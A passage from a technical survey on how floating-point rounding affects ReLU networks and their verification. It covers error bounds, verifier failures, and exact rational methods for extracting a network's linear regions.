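Subtracting z and taking absolute values gives the bound:

|ẑ − z| ≤ γ(n + 1) · S, where S = |w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ| + |b|.

For small ku, γ(k) is barely larger than ku, so the bound is roughly the number of operations times the unit roundoff times S.

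For a neuron with 64 inputs and S = 10, γ(65) is about 3.9e-6 in single precision, so the preactivation can be off by up to 3.9e-5. This is 39 times Gurobi's default tolerance of 1e-6, which also measures error in the preactivation unless the row has been rescaled. Tightening the tolerance may therefore bring little benefit if the network runs in single precision. In double precision, the bound is 7.2e-14, about 14 million times smaller than the tolerance, so the solver is likely to be the larger source of error.

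#### Why boundaries are the weak spot

The bound depends on S, which can be large even when z is close to zero. El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, express this with the condition number S/|z|. The relative error of a preactivation is at most about nu times this number, which grows without limit as the input approaches the neuron's boundary. In a three-layer digit classifier, they found that |z| varied far more from neuron to neuron than S did, so the condition number depended mostly on how close each preactivation was to zero.

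A neuron changes state only if the error is at least as large as |z|, so the partition gives the correct state wherever |z| exceeds the error bound, but the state is uncertain closer to the boundary. If the 64-input neuron's weight vector has length 1, this uncertain band extends up to 3.9e-5 on either side of the boundary. The running network may never produce the activation pattern of a region that lies entirely within the band.

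#### Worst case and typical case

Rounding errors rarely all point in the same direction, so the actual error is usually much smaller than the worst-case bound. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) notes that worst-case analysis greatly overestimates the error of large computations in low precision. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) also uses a probabilistic bound, which replaces γ(k) with roughly 4u√k and holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the individual errors behave like random ones. This halves the worst-case bound to 1.9e-5 for 65 operations and divides it by eight for 1,025.

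The probabilistic bound is useful for estimating how a network will behave, but it cannot replace γ in a proof about every input. The rounding errors at a given input are fixed numbers, and for some inputs they can accumulate instead of cancelling.

### From layer to layer

In later layers, a neuron's inputs already contain errors. Let hⱼ be the ideal outputs of the previous layer and eⱼ a bound on the error in each. For a neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b, the computed preactivation is off by at most

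Σ|wⱼ|eⱼ + γ(n + 1) · (Σ|wⱼ|(|hⱼ| + eⱼ) + |b|).

The first sum is the error carried into the neuron from the previous layer. The rest is new rounding error, which depends on the values the machine actually multiplies, and these can be as large as |hⱼ| + eⱼ.

The ReLU adds no rounding error, because it returns either its argument or 0. It also never enlarges an existing error, since |ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)| ≤ |p − q| for all p and q. The expression above therefore also bounds the error in the neuron's output, and it serves as eⱼ for the next layer.

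For this reason, the bound holds even if the running network has the wrong activation pattern. Suppose the ideal preactivation is 1e-5 and the computed one is −2e-5. The ideal neuron is active and outputs 1e-5, while the running neuron is inactive and outputs 0. The preactivations differ by 3e-5, but the outputs differ by only 1e-5. If the unit instead jumped from 0 to 1 at zero, the same error would change its output by 1.

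If every neuron in three successive layers has 64 inputs, an S of 10 and weights whose absolute values add up to 4, the bound in single precision is 3.9e-5 after the first layer, 1.9e-4 after the second and 8.1e-4 after the third. Most of the growth comes from the weights, which can multiply the error from the previous layer by 4. In double precision, the bound after three layers is 1.5e-12.

This bound extends statements about output values from the perfect partition to the running network. If the partition shows that an output stays at least 0.01 below a limit, and the total rounding error is at most 8.1e-4, then the running output also stays below the limit. The proof needs an error bound that holds throughout a region. Each hⱼ is affine within a region, so the error bound is a convex function of the input and, if the region is bounded, is largest at a corner. In unbounded regions, S can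 grow without limit, and the bound grows with it.

Murray does the same calculation with vector lengths instead of individual neurons, for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen one. If D is the error bound for the previous layer's output vector and r bounds that vector's length, the next layer's bound is

(‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) · D + κ‖|W|‖ · r + u‖b‖,

plus a tiny term for underflow. Here κ is about (n + 1)u, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and |W| is the matrix of absolute values. This version needs only a few numbers per layer, but it no longer shows which neurons cause the error.

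Statements about activation patterns do not transfer in this way. Two neurons with preactivations x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ + 1 are both inactive only on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, a flat region like the one in the network for |x − y|. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2⁻⁶⁰, the input used in the first section, a double-precision program that adds from left to right gets 0 for both preactivations. The running network therefore has the flat region's pattern at this point off the line, and at many others nearby. An extraction program may have deleted the region because it has no interior. The output is still within the bound, but a claim such as "one of these two neurons is active everywhere except on the line" holds for the ideal network but not for the running one.

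### One bound for every order of addition

The bound holds for any order of addition, although the derivation assumed left-to-right addition. Adding n products and a bias always takes n additions, and each term takes part in each addition at most once. A term therefore picks up at most n factors from additions and one from its multiplication. Murray states the bound for every order based on a textbook theorem, but the accompanying machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition.

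The bound can be smaller for a particular order of addition. If the program adds the 65 terms in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each term goes through at most seven additions. For S = 10 in single precision, this lowers the bound from 3.9e-5 to 4.8e-6, but the smaller bound holds only for software that adds in this order.

Each machine's result lies within γ(n + 1)·S of the ideal value, so the results from two machines differ by at most twice that amount.

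#### What interval analysis can miss

Many verifiers handle rounding with interval analysis. They replace every number with an interval and round its lower end down and its upper end up, so the interval always contains the value exact arithmetic would give. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval is still not guaranteed to contain the value the deployed network computes.

Their proof uses the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴. If the verifier adds the two ones first, every step is exact in single precision, and its interval contains only 2²⁴ + 2. If the deployed network starts with 2²⁴, adding each 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The verifier's interval is therefore correct for the ideal network but doesn't contain the deployed network's output.

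The γ bound covers both results. With three terms and no multiplications, it allows an error of γ(2)·(2²⁴ + 2), which is just over 2, and the actual error is exactly 2. Interval analysis measures the rounding in one particular calculation, while γ allows for the worst rounding in any of the calculations.

Some verifiers widen their intervals by a small error term at each step to allow for rounding in the network. Szász and colleagues show that this can still fail, using the sum of nine ones and 2²⁴. A network that starts with the large number gets 2²⁴, but a verifier that adds the ones first gets a widened lower limit about 4 above that, so its interval excludes the network's result.

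If the order of additions is fixed and known, interval analysis along that order contains the running network's result. If the order is unknown, a verifier could look for the one that gives the smallest or largest sum, but there is no simple rule for finding it. For the numbers 2²⁴, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2²⁴ + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2²⁴ + 4. The exact sum is 2²⁴ + 3.75. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general.

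Ten verifier configurations were tested on four kinds of specially designed network. On the same two kinds, all ten missed behaviour that could occur in deployment. Because the networks were built to provoke this failure, the result does not show how often verifiers fail on ordinary networks.

### What the bound assumes

Even with the right number of inputs, the formula can fail if values fall outside the normal range of the machine's number format, or if the machine accumulates in a different precision or does not compute an ordinary dot product. The input and the stored weights must also be the ones the partition uses. For example, if the software first rounds a double-precision sensor reading to single precision, the conversion error must be included in the first layer as eⱼ.

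#### No overflow or underflow

Overflow occurs when a result exceeds the largest number in the format, and no relative error bound holds after that. Whether a sum overflows also depends on the order of its terms. The largest number in half precision is 65,504, so 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 overflows at the first addition, while 60,000 − 60,000 + 60,000 does not overflow. Murray therefore checks the sum of the absolute products, enlarged to allow for rounding, which limits every partial sum in every order. This check has to alternate with the error bound from layer to layer, because a layer's error bound is valid only if that layer does not overflow, and the next layer's overflow check needs that error bound.

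Underflow occurs when a result is so close to zero that the format can no longer store all its digits. In single precision, this can add an absolute error of up to 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 7e-46, to a multiplication, which is negligible for most purposes. In half precision the limit is 2⁻²⁵, so 64 products can together add about 1.9e-6. Additions in this range are exact if the machine keeps these subnormal numbers. Some software, including TensorFlow in single precision, replaces them with zero, which requires a larger error term.

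#### Known accumulation precision

The unit roundoff in the formula has to match the precision in which the machine adds, which may differ from the precision of the stored weights. El Arar and colleagues note that accelerators usually store weights in a short format and accumulate in a longer one, while general-purpose processors can gain speed from shorter accumulation. For the neuron with 64 inputs and S = 10, this choice has a large effect:

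| Format for products and sums | Unit roundoff | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1.1e-16 | 7.2e-14 |
| Single precision | 6.0e-8 | 3.9e-5 |
| Half precision | 4.9e-4 | 0.33 |
| BFloat16 (16 bits, with fewer digits and a wider range) | 3.9e-3 | 3.4 |
| FP8-E4M3 (8 bits) | 0.0625 | none, since 65u exceeds 1 |

If ku is 1 or more, (1 + u)ᵏ − 1 still gives a valid bound, but it is of little use. One of Murray's image classifiers has 3,072 inputs, so in half precision the bound on its first layer's error is about 3.5 times S, which is more than the largest value the preactivation can have.

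Low-precision number formats also change activation patterns in practice. El Arar and colleagues found that a small percentage of the ReLU outputs in their digit classifier were zero in single precision but nonzero in 8-bit arithmetic, or vice versa. They expected these differences to have little effect on accuracy, but each one is an error when the activation pattern is used to identify the input's region.

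#### Ordinary dot products

The bound assumes that the machine computes the products wᵢxᵢ and adds them. The Winograd algorithm and methods based on the Fourier transform speed up convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter over an image. They instead combine inputs with one another first, multiply the combinations and then recover the result. Rounding errors arise in intermediate values that do not appear in S, so these methods need their own bounds. Jia and Rinard report that Winograd convolution is faster than the alternatives but has larger errors, and they suggest that verifiers should state which implementations their results cover.

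A fused multiply-add, by contrast, stays within the bound, because it computes a·b + c with one rounding instead of two, so some terms have fewer rounding-error factors. It can still change a neuron's state. For example, the preactivation 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ has an ideal value of 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.1. If a double-precision program rounds both products, they cancel exactly and the neuron is inactive. If it rounds the first product and then uses a fused multiply-add for the second, the first product's rounding error remains, so the result is about 8.3e-19 and the neuron is active.

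### Differences between machines

Users rarely choose the order of operations. Yao and colleagues explain that chip makers' libraries rearrange sums and merge neighbouring operations for speed, and that the scheduling of parallel threads can change the order again between runs.

Szász and colleagues ran order-sensitive networks in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten images. For one of these networks, changing any one of the three factors could move its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11% or back. Ordinary networks are not this sensitive, but the experiment confirms that an incidental setting such as batch size changes the order of addition.

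Manino and colleagues point out that exchange formats such as ONNX, which developers use to move networks between programs, omit many implementation details that affect the computed result. An extraction program that reads such a file can therefore define the ideal network, but not a unique running network.

On typical hardware, the differences are small. Yao and colleagues compared four types of GPU in single precision on an image classifier and two language models, and usually found average differences of 1e-6 to 1e-5 per operation. For the language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times below the theoretical worst case. The differences did not build up systematically with depth, although the layerwise bound allows them to multiply. Agreement between GPUs is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because two machines that round the same way can share an error.

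### What happens in trained networks

Jia and Rinard gave early evidence that rounding can invalidate a proof about a trained network. They trained image classifiers to be robust to small changes and checked them with the verifier MIPVerify. They then looked for images that the running network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled out misclassification. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of computing the convolutions, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

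The number of failures varied with the implementation. Winograd convolution had 32 failures in 64 cases, while each of the other four methods had between 8 and 18. The total of 82 failures in 320 cases is not a failure rate for everyday images, because the researchers had adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier's proof only just succeeded. Some of the failures may have come from round-off in MIPVerify's solver and not from the running network.

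Murray's experiments remove this ambiguity by using a formally verified certifier that calculates entirely in exact rational arithmetic. Its proofs are therefore correct for the ideal network, and any counterexample must come from execution error. For three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, Murray found counterexamples only when the permitted change to the image was tiny, between about 4e-8 and 2e-6. The corresponding changes were 4e-4 to 9e-3 in half precision and 1e-16 to 5e-15 in double precision. At the much larger changes for which people normally certify these networks, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples in single precision. The search was not exhaustive, but the result suggests that rounding seldom matters for such networks unless two classes are almost tied.

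The outcome changed when Murray added large constants to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer, much as 2²⁴ cancels in the two-neuron example. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the running network classified differently. The same change produced 204 such failures in a clothing classifier and 370 in an object classifier. Neither the accuracy nor the number of certified images indicated the problem, but the sum of absolute terms, S, would have, because the large constants enter it without cancelling.

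## What does exact rational arithmetic fix, and what does it cost?

A program that calculates with fractions instead of rounded numbers can extract the partition of the ideal network without any extraction error. Execution error remains, because it arises when the network itself runs. The drawback is that coefficients that start with 24 significant bits can need several hundred a few steps later. Most practical programs therefore calculate mainly in floating point and use fractions only to confirm or correct the result.

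### The stored network as a set of fractions

Stored weights are fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so the ideal network's inequalities and affine maps have rational coefficients. For example, the single-precision number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/2²⁷. Every finite single-precision number is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁴⁹, and every finite double is a multiple of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) formally distinguishes two ways to read the same file. In a rational network, the weights and biases are fractions. In a quantised network, they are values in a finite-width arithmetic that includes a rounding rule. Exact extraction treats the file as a rational network.

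### Questions with a definite answer

Each numerical decision in an extraction program depends on the sign of a number that the program computes from the weights by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In rational arithmetic the sign is always correct, however small the number. This settles five questions:

- Is a region empty? The phantom pattern of the sliver network requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ δ, which is impossible for any positive δ, so the pattern never enters the list.
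- Is a region flat? The sliver has an interior and the line x = y does not. No radius threshold is needed to separate them.
- Do two neurons share a boundary? They do exactly when one row is a multiple of the other.
- Is a row redundant? Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, call a row weakly redundant if the other rows allow points on its boundary but none beyond it. The row x + y ≤ 0 beside x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0 is of this kind. An exact program computes a margin of 0 and drops it.
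- Do two affine maps or two outputs tie? The program compares fractions, so it merges two regions only if their maps really agree.

Exact arithmetic also distinguishes the triangle with sides of 2⁻⁵⁵ from the empty region opposite it. But it does not fix an algorithm that is wrong in theory. For example, a search that flips one neuron at a time still gets stuck where two boundaries coincide.

### What has to change in an extraction program

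Switching to rational arithmetic is not enough, because some standard steps produce irrational numbers and others lose the stored values before the calculation starts.

#### Scaling rows

Reachable Polyhedral Marching divides each row by its Euclidean length. The row (1, 1) has length √2, so its scaled coefficients are irrational. An exact program can instead multiply each row, including its constant, by a common denominator and then divide the resulting integers by their greatest common divisor. For example, (0.5, 0.25, −0.75) becomes (2, 1, −3), and (−1, −0.5, 1.5) becomes (−2, −1, 3). These results differ only in sign, so the two neurons share a boundary and are active on opposite sides of it. The paper's rule for crossing a facet then compares integers and needs no tolerance.

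If the program also passes the rows to a floating-point solver, it can divide each row by the power of two closest to its length. This scaling is exact and keeps the lengths close to 1, so the solver's tolerance still corresponds to roughly the same distance for every neuron.

The test for the largest inscribed ball uses the same lengths, but a program can replace them all with 1 if it only needs to know whether an interior exists. Avis and Jordan use a linear program of this form, which finds the largest t such that every inequality holds with at least t to spare. This t is no longer a radius, but it can be positive exactly when the region has an interior. All-zero rows must be removed first, because 0 ≤ 0 leaves nothing to spare and would make a full-dimensional region look flat.

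A program should also test for flatness before it removes duplicates. Avis and Jordan give an example with the equation 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ = 0 and the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and −6 − x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 0. Adding twice the equation to the second inequality gives the first, so each is redundant given the other, and a program that tests them separately would delete both. A full-dimensional region has no hidden equations, so each facet has only one row up to scaling, and sorting the reduced rows brings all duplicates together.

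#### Reading the weights

A program must read the weights from their stored bits rather than from printed decimals. Software often prints the shortest decimal that rounds to the same floating-point number, so a single-precision weight of 13421773/2²⁷ appears as 0.1. A program that reads this text as the fraction 1/10 extracts a different ideal network. Printing nine significant digits is enough to identify any single-precision number, but the decimal 0.100000001 still does not exactly equal the stored value.

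This mistake is easy to make with exact solvers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes file readers that turn every coefficient into a fraction without rounding, so such a solver reads "0.1" as 1/10. The extraction program should write either the fraction itself or the complete decimal expansion, which is finite for any floating-point number.

#### Folding batch normalisation

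After training, batch normalisation applies a fixed affine map to each preactivation z:

γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

Here μ and v are a stored mean and variance, γ and β are trained numbers, and ε is a small constant. Developers often fold this map into the layer before it, which multiplies that layer's weights by γ/√(v + ε). The square root is usually irrational, so the folded weights usually are too.

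A program can keep the roots as symbols and still decide every comparison, but each neuron may contribute a different root, and the amount of computation soon becomes very large. The practical alternative is to fold batch normalisation into the weights and biases once, round the results, and treat the folded network as the ideal network. The partition then describes the folded network, so if the deployed software still runs batch normalisation as a separate step, a proof about that software needs a bound on the difference between it and the folded network.

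### How long the numbers get

Suppose each layer's weights are 24-bit integers over a common denominator. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, a coefficient in a third-layer row is a sum over all paths from one input to one neuron. There are 64 · 64 = 2¹² paths, and each contributes a product of three weights, which needs up to 72 bits. The sum therefore needs up to 72 + 12 = 84 bits.

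A corner of a region in a four-dimensional input space is the solution to four linear equations in four unknowns. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate is one 4 × 4 determinant divided by another. Each determinant is a signed sum of 24 products of four 84-bit coefficients, so it can have up to 4 · 84 + 5 = 341 bits. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (Gleixner and Steffy, 2019) derives a general bound of this kind for the denominators in a linear program's solution.

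These estimates ignore exponent spread. A layer's common denominator must be large enough to represent its smallest non-zero weight exactly. If the largest weight is about 2²⁰ times the smallest, its numerator then needs 24 + 20 = 44 bits. A single weight near 10⁻¹² among others near 1 adds 40 bits. The widest possible spread in single precision gives 277-bit integers.

The bit length grows additively with depth. Each additional layer of width 64 adds 24 bits for its weights, 6 for the sum, and however many its exponent spread requires.

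| Network (width 64) | Inputs | Bits per coefficient | Bits per determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 8-bit integer weights | 4 | 36 | 149 |
| 3 layers, single precision | 4 | 84 | 341 |
| 3 layers, single precision | 8 | 84 | 688 |
| 3 layers, single precision, spread of 20 bits | 4 | 144 | 581 |
| 3 layers, double precision | 4 | 171 | 689 |
| 10 layers, single precision | 4 | 294 | 1,181 |

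The determinants also limit how small a non-zero result can be. With integer rows, the value of any row at a corner is an integer divided by such a determinant, so in the second case in the table it is either exactly zero or at least 2⁻³⁴¹ in magnitude. No tolerance available in double-precision software can always distinguish a zero value from a non-zero one.

Theoretical bounds can be far too pessimistic for ordinary linear programs. Gleixner and Steffy give an example with six variables and small integer coefficients, for which a classical theorem requires an accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁰⁵⁹, although no corner has a denominator above 8. Networks are less likely to have such small denominators, because their rows are usually dense and the last bits of trained weights have no pattern that would make the fractions simplify. The estimates in the table are therefore probably close to typical lengths.

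### Exact linear programming

The obvious method is to run the simplex algorithm entirely in fractions. Gleixner and Steffy report that this is much slower than floating point, and that the time depends heavily on the length of the intermediate numbers. Faster methods use the basis by which the simplex method describes each corner. For a region, the basis amounts to a list of d rows that hold with equality at that corner. Because the list is discrete, it contains no rounding errors, unlike the computed coordinates, and a program can solve those d equations again in fractions.

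In the sliver network, the redundancy test for x ≤ 0 maximises x subject to x ≤ δ and x ≤ 1. If the solver returns x ≤ δ as the row that holds with equality, the exact maximum is δ. Since δ is greater than 0, the row x ≤ 0 is needed, even if the solver's own value for the maximum was off by a millionth. If the solver returns x ≤ 1 instead, the exact point x = 1 violates x ≤ δ, so the check rejects the basis.

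#### More digits or repeated corrections

When the check fails, the solver QSopt_ex repeats the calculation with longer floating-point numbers. It goes from double precision to 128 bits and then increases the length by half each time (Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner, 2023, *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization*). The tolerances also shrink. One that starts at 1e-6 falls to about 3e-11 at the first step, which is small enough to expose the phantom pattern with δ = 1e-7.

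SoPlex, another solver, keeps solving in double precision but magnifies the remaining error. For the phantom pattern, the first solution might be x = 0, which violates x ≥ δ by δ. SoPlex computes this error in rational arithmetic, multiplies it by 1/δ and looks for a correction y with y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. These constraints conflict by a full unit, so a double-precision solver detects the conflict. SoPlex then confirms that the problem is infeasible by solving an auxiliary problem exactly. For feasible problems, it scales the correction back down, adds it to the solution and repeats until the basis passes the exact check.

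SoPlex can also try to recover fractions directly from very accurate decimals. For a denominator of up to 341 bits, the theorem behind this method requires an error below 2⁻⁶⁸³, or about 206 correct decimal places. Checking the basis suits extraction better because solving four equations exactly is likely to take less computation.

#### Reported speeds

Gleixner and Steffy compared the methods on 1,202 linear programs with a limit of two hours each. SoPlex with basis checks solved 1,191 and QSopt_ex solved 1,163. On the 492 problems that all methods solved and at least one found non-trivial, SoPlex averaged 8.5 seconds and QSopt_ex averaged 15.6. QSopt_ex needed only double precision for 324 of these problems. Solving the basis equations exactly took less than 0.1 seconds in 901 cases, but it took more than 90% of the total time on 21 problems.

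Repeated correction depends on the floating-point solver returning a reasonable first answer. Eifler and colleagues tested only problems where the first basis was wrong. Of 84 such problems from standard collections, correction alone solved 44, while a combination that also raises the precision when necessary solved 79. Of 91 especially difficult ones, the two methods solved 26 and 91. The failed runs aborted rather than returning wrong answers. This matters in extraction because an aborted test can go to another solver, but a wrong "empty" result would silently remove a region.

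These benchmarks contain large problems with mostly zero coefficients, whereas an extraction program solves very many small, dense ones. For four inputs and 128 rows, checking that a corner satisfies every row requires solving one 4 × 4 system and doing about 500 multiplications of long numbers. A single test therefore needs a modest amount of exact arithmetic, and the number of tests is the larger problem.

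#### Mixed-integer programs

A mixed-integer program can describe all activation patterns at once by giving each neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. MIPVerify uses this form, and rounding inside its solvers produced the false robustness proofs described earlier. The open-source solver SCIP added an exact mode for such problems in version 10. This mode replaces many rational calculations with floating-point ones rounded in a safe direction, and calls an exact linear-program solver when these are not enough.

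Hojny and colleagues tested SCIP's exact mode on a standard benchmark. It solved 161 runs to optimality, against 342 for SCIP's default settings. On runs that every version solved, the exact mode took 6.8 times as long as the default and 3.6 times as long as a floating-point version limited to the same features. The techniques that the exact mode lacks account for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The benchmark does not test neural networks, and the slowdown varies greatly between problems.

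### Exact software for polyhedra

cddlib is one of two older libraries that work directly with polyhedra. Programmers can compile it with either doubles or fractions from GMP, a library for numbers of any length. According to its manual (*cddlibman.tex*, distributed by Debian), cddlib suits highly degenerate inputs and linear programs with many rows but few variables. Extraction produces linear programs of this shape. cddlib can also test systems with several strict inequalities, so a program can define "active" as strictly positive. In *Polyhedral Computation Codes* (Fukuda, 2004), cddlib's developer calls the exact version of the earlier program cdd+ "much slower" but gives no figure.

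The other library, lrslib, uses only exact arithmetic. It starts with 64-bit integers and switches to 128-bit integers, then to GMP, when a number might overflow. ManKier's *lrslib* manual page reports that problems that fit in 64 bits typically run three to four times faster than with GMP, and those that fit in 128 bits run twice as fast. Extraction rarely benefits from these speedups, because 84-bit coefficients don't fit in 64 bits and the product of two of them doesn't fit in 128.

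The choice of algorithm can matter more than the arithmetic. Avis and Jordan timed exact redundancy removal on a problem with six variables and 40,000 rows, only 261 of which were needed. Testing each row against all the other remaining rows took 2,814 seconds on one processor core and 145 seconds on 160 cores. Clarkson's algorithm, as implemented in cddlib, took 83 seconds.

Clarkson's algorithm keeps a list of rows already shown to be necessary and uses a linear program to test each new row against only that list. If some point satisfies every row on the list but violates the new row, the algorithm follows a straight line from an interior point of the region towards that point. The first boundary it meets belongs to a necessary row, which joins the list. If it meets several boundaries at once, as can happen where three boundary lines cross, the algorithm needs an additional search to choose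 a necessary row. In Gaines and Bi's network with 128 neurons and an average of at most 16 facets per region, most of these linear programs would have no more than about 16 rows.

At 83 seconds for 40,000 rows, one test takes about 2 milliseconds. The largest five-input networks of Gaines and Bi need about 320 million tests each, which would take nearly eight days on one core at that speed. This estimate is rough because the benchmark has a different shape and its numbers may have fewer digits. However, regions can be processed in parallel, so exact arithmetic seems feasible for partitions with a few million regions.

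### Calculating in floating point and repairing in fractions

Yu and Monniaux (2019), in *An efficient parametric linear programming solver and application to polyhedral projection*, avoid most of this overhead in a closely related problem. Their program projects a polyhedron onto fewer dimensions, an operation analysts use to prove properties of software. It divides a parameter space into polyhedra, each with one affine function, and moves from region to region. This partition has the same form as that of a ReLU network.

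For each new region, the program takes these steps:

1. It solves a linear program at one point with GLPK, a floating-point solver, and keeps only the basis.
2. It recomputes the region and its affine function from the basis in fractions. If the exact solution turns out to be infeasible, a rational simplex solver takes over.
3. It removes redundant rows in floating point and marks the doubtful ones for an exact test.
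4. It picks a point beyond each remaining facet as the start of another region.

A region can also look flat after conversion to floating point, because two nearly parallel sides may round to the same line. The program then moves all sides inwards by a fixed amount and tests the result in fractions. Any amount works because the regions in this problem are cones, which widen without limit. For the bounded regions of a network, the program with the variable t from the section on row scaling serves the same purpose as this fixed shift. At the end, the first program checks for facets without a neighbour and computes any missing region exactly.

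Before they added the exact checks, Yu and Monniaux compared about 1.75 million polyhedra with the results of an exact library. In three cases, rounding had lost one face. With the checks, the results were identical. The method is fast because such failures are rare, so the exact solver rarely has to run. Failures may be more common in trained networks, whose rows have much longer coefficients and more nearly parallel boundaries.

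On polyhedra from eleven real programs, the method took between 0.3 and 12.5 milliseconds per polyhedron on average. It was faster than the exact library Apron on two of the eleven programs, including the hardest, where Apron took 256 milliseconds. A third library, ELINA, was faster than both on all eleven.

One of their safety arguments does not apply to extracting polyhedra from ReLU networks. If the floating-point step wrongly deletes a row, the polyhedron becomes too large. That is harmless in their application, because a property that holds on a larger set also holds on the smaller one. In a network's partition, however, an enlarged region overlaps its neighbours and assigns the wrong affine map to some of their inputs. An extraction program that copies this design must therefore check each deletion in exact arithmetic.

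### Neural-network tools that use exact arithmetic

*Tropical Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024) provides a library for the computer-algebra system OSCAR that finds the linear regions of a ReLU network symbolically. The library writes the network as the difference of two functions, each the maximum of several affine expressions. The points where a given expression is largest form a polyhedron, and the network is affine on each overlap between a polyhedron of the first function and one of the second. The library discards empty and flat overlaps, then joins those that have the same affine map and touch, even at a single point. Its count of linear regions can therefore be lower than the number of open connected regions.

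The method is slow even for tiny networks. With three inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons, it took an average of 38.5 seconds to find about 15 regions, whereas estimates from sampled gradients took at most about a second. The fractions may not account for all of this time, because the algebraic form can also contain many expressions that never attain the maximum. A large number of inputs does not by itself prevent the method from working, since the library found all nine regions of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and four hidden neurons.

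Lezeau and colleagues suggest using the exact counts to judge sampling methods, but in their own comparison sampling gave higher counts, even though it can miss regions. For networks with two inputs and six hidden neurons, the symbolic average was 11.84 regions, while the sampled averages ranged from 14.3 to 18.6. The gap could arise because they drew new random networks for each method, or because their sampling procedure can count one region more than once.

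Murray's robustness certifier also uses exact rational arithmetic throughout. It can handle much larger networks because it bounds how fast the outputs can change instead of listing regions.

### Symbolic perturbation

Coinciding boundaries still need special treatment in exact arithmetic. One approach is to shift each boundary by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than any ordinary positive number. The program stores each number with its infinitesimal parts and compares those parts only when the ordinary parts are equal, so the shift never changes a decision that was already clear. A random shift of 1e-9 can change such a decision and eliminate a very thin region that actually exists.

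In the linear program that Yu and Monniaux solve, several bases can describe the same corner, which produces overlapping regions with the same affine function. They add a different infinitesimal to the constant of each constraint, so that only one basis remains optimal at each point inside a region. This removes the overlaps without changing the affine functions.

The method has a drawback when applied to a network's biases, because it gives the partition of a slightly different network. Suppose two neurons have preactivations x and −x, which become x + ε₁ and −x + ε₂ with both shifts positive. Their boundaries are then at −ε₁ and ε₂, and both neurons are active between them. A search that flips one neuron at a time can cross this infinitesimal gap and find both half-lines, but the resulting list includes the pattern (1, 1) as a full-dimensional region, although in the original network it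 holds only at a point. With negative shifts, the extra pattern would be (0, 0) instead.

In the Lyapunov example with eight neurons, the perturbation could increase the number of regions from 16 to 37. It may also make the function's value at the origin infinitesimal instead of zero, so a proof for the perturbed network would not establish the original condition.

A program can avoid these errors if it uses the perturbation only to guide the search. Afterwards it sets the infinitesimals to zero, deletes the regions that have become flat and connects the neighbours on either side. No full-dimensional region of the original network is lost, because each contains a ball that an infinitesimal shift cannot remove. If a neuron's preactivation is zero on a whole region, its state there depends on the sign of the shift, so the program also has to reset that state according to its own convention.

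### Exact for the ideal network only

Even an error-free rational partition does not describe the rounding that occurs when the network runs. Exact extraction correctly gives the two-neuron network with biases 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ a slope of 1, but in single precision its output still jumps from 0 to 2.

Running the controller itself in exact arithmetic would close this gap. With three layers of width 64, four single-precision inputs and no exponent spread, the third layer's preactivations need about 84 + 24 + 2 = 110 bits, which fits in a 128-bit integer. In practice, weights and inputs usually have enough exponent spread to exceed 128 bits. The controller would then need longer integers, or its designers would have to round the weights to a common scale and extract the partition from the rounded network.

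## Can floating-point results be certified without exact arithmetic throughout?

Most decisions can be certified without exact arithmetic throughout. A linear-program solver can be wrong about whether a region is empty, but it also returns numbers, such as a point or a list of multipliers, and a short calculation can check whether they prove the solver's answer. This calculation can also run in floating point if it rounds every intermediate result in the unfavourable direction. Only decisions that depend on an exact tie generally need exact fractions.

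### Three certificates

Each certificate concerns a region Ax ≤ b inside a box, which limits every input xⱼ to an interval from lⱼ to uⱼ.

#### Emptiness

Multiply each row by a non-negative number yᵢ and add the results. Every point of the region satisfies the combined inequality (yᵀA)x ≤ yᵀb. If its left side exceeds yᵀb everywhere in the box, the region has no points. The program therefore checks whether

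min over the box of (yᵀA)x > yᵀb.

The minimum needs no solver. If r = Aᵀy, it is the sum over all inputs of the smaller of rⱼlⱼ and rⱼuⱼ.

In the sliver network, the phantom pattern has the rows x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −δ, with δ = 1e-7. Adding the rows with weights y = (1, 1) gives 0 ≤ −1e-7, which is false, so the region is empty.

A solver with a tolerance of 1e-6 may report this pattern as feasible, and then it need not return multipliers that prove it infeasible. The linear program for the largest inscribed ball avoids this problem because it has a solution even when the region is empty. The solver returns the radius and a multiplier for each row, here ½ and ½. The radius may be wrong by a millionth, but these multipliers still prove that the region is empty.

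#### Redundancy

Let A′x ≤ b′ be all the rows except row k. Non-negative multipliers y prove that row k is redundant if

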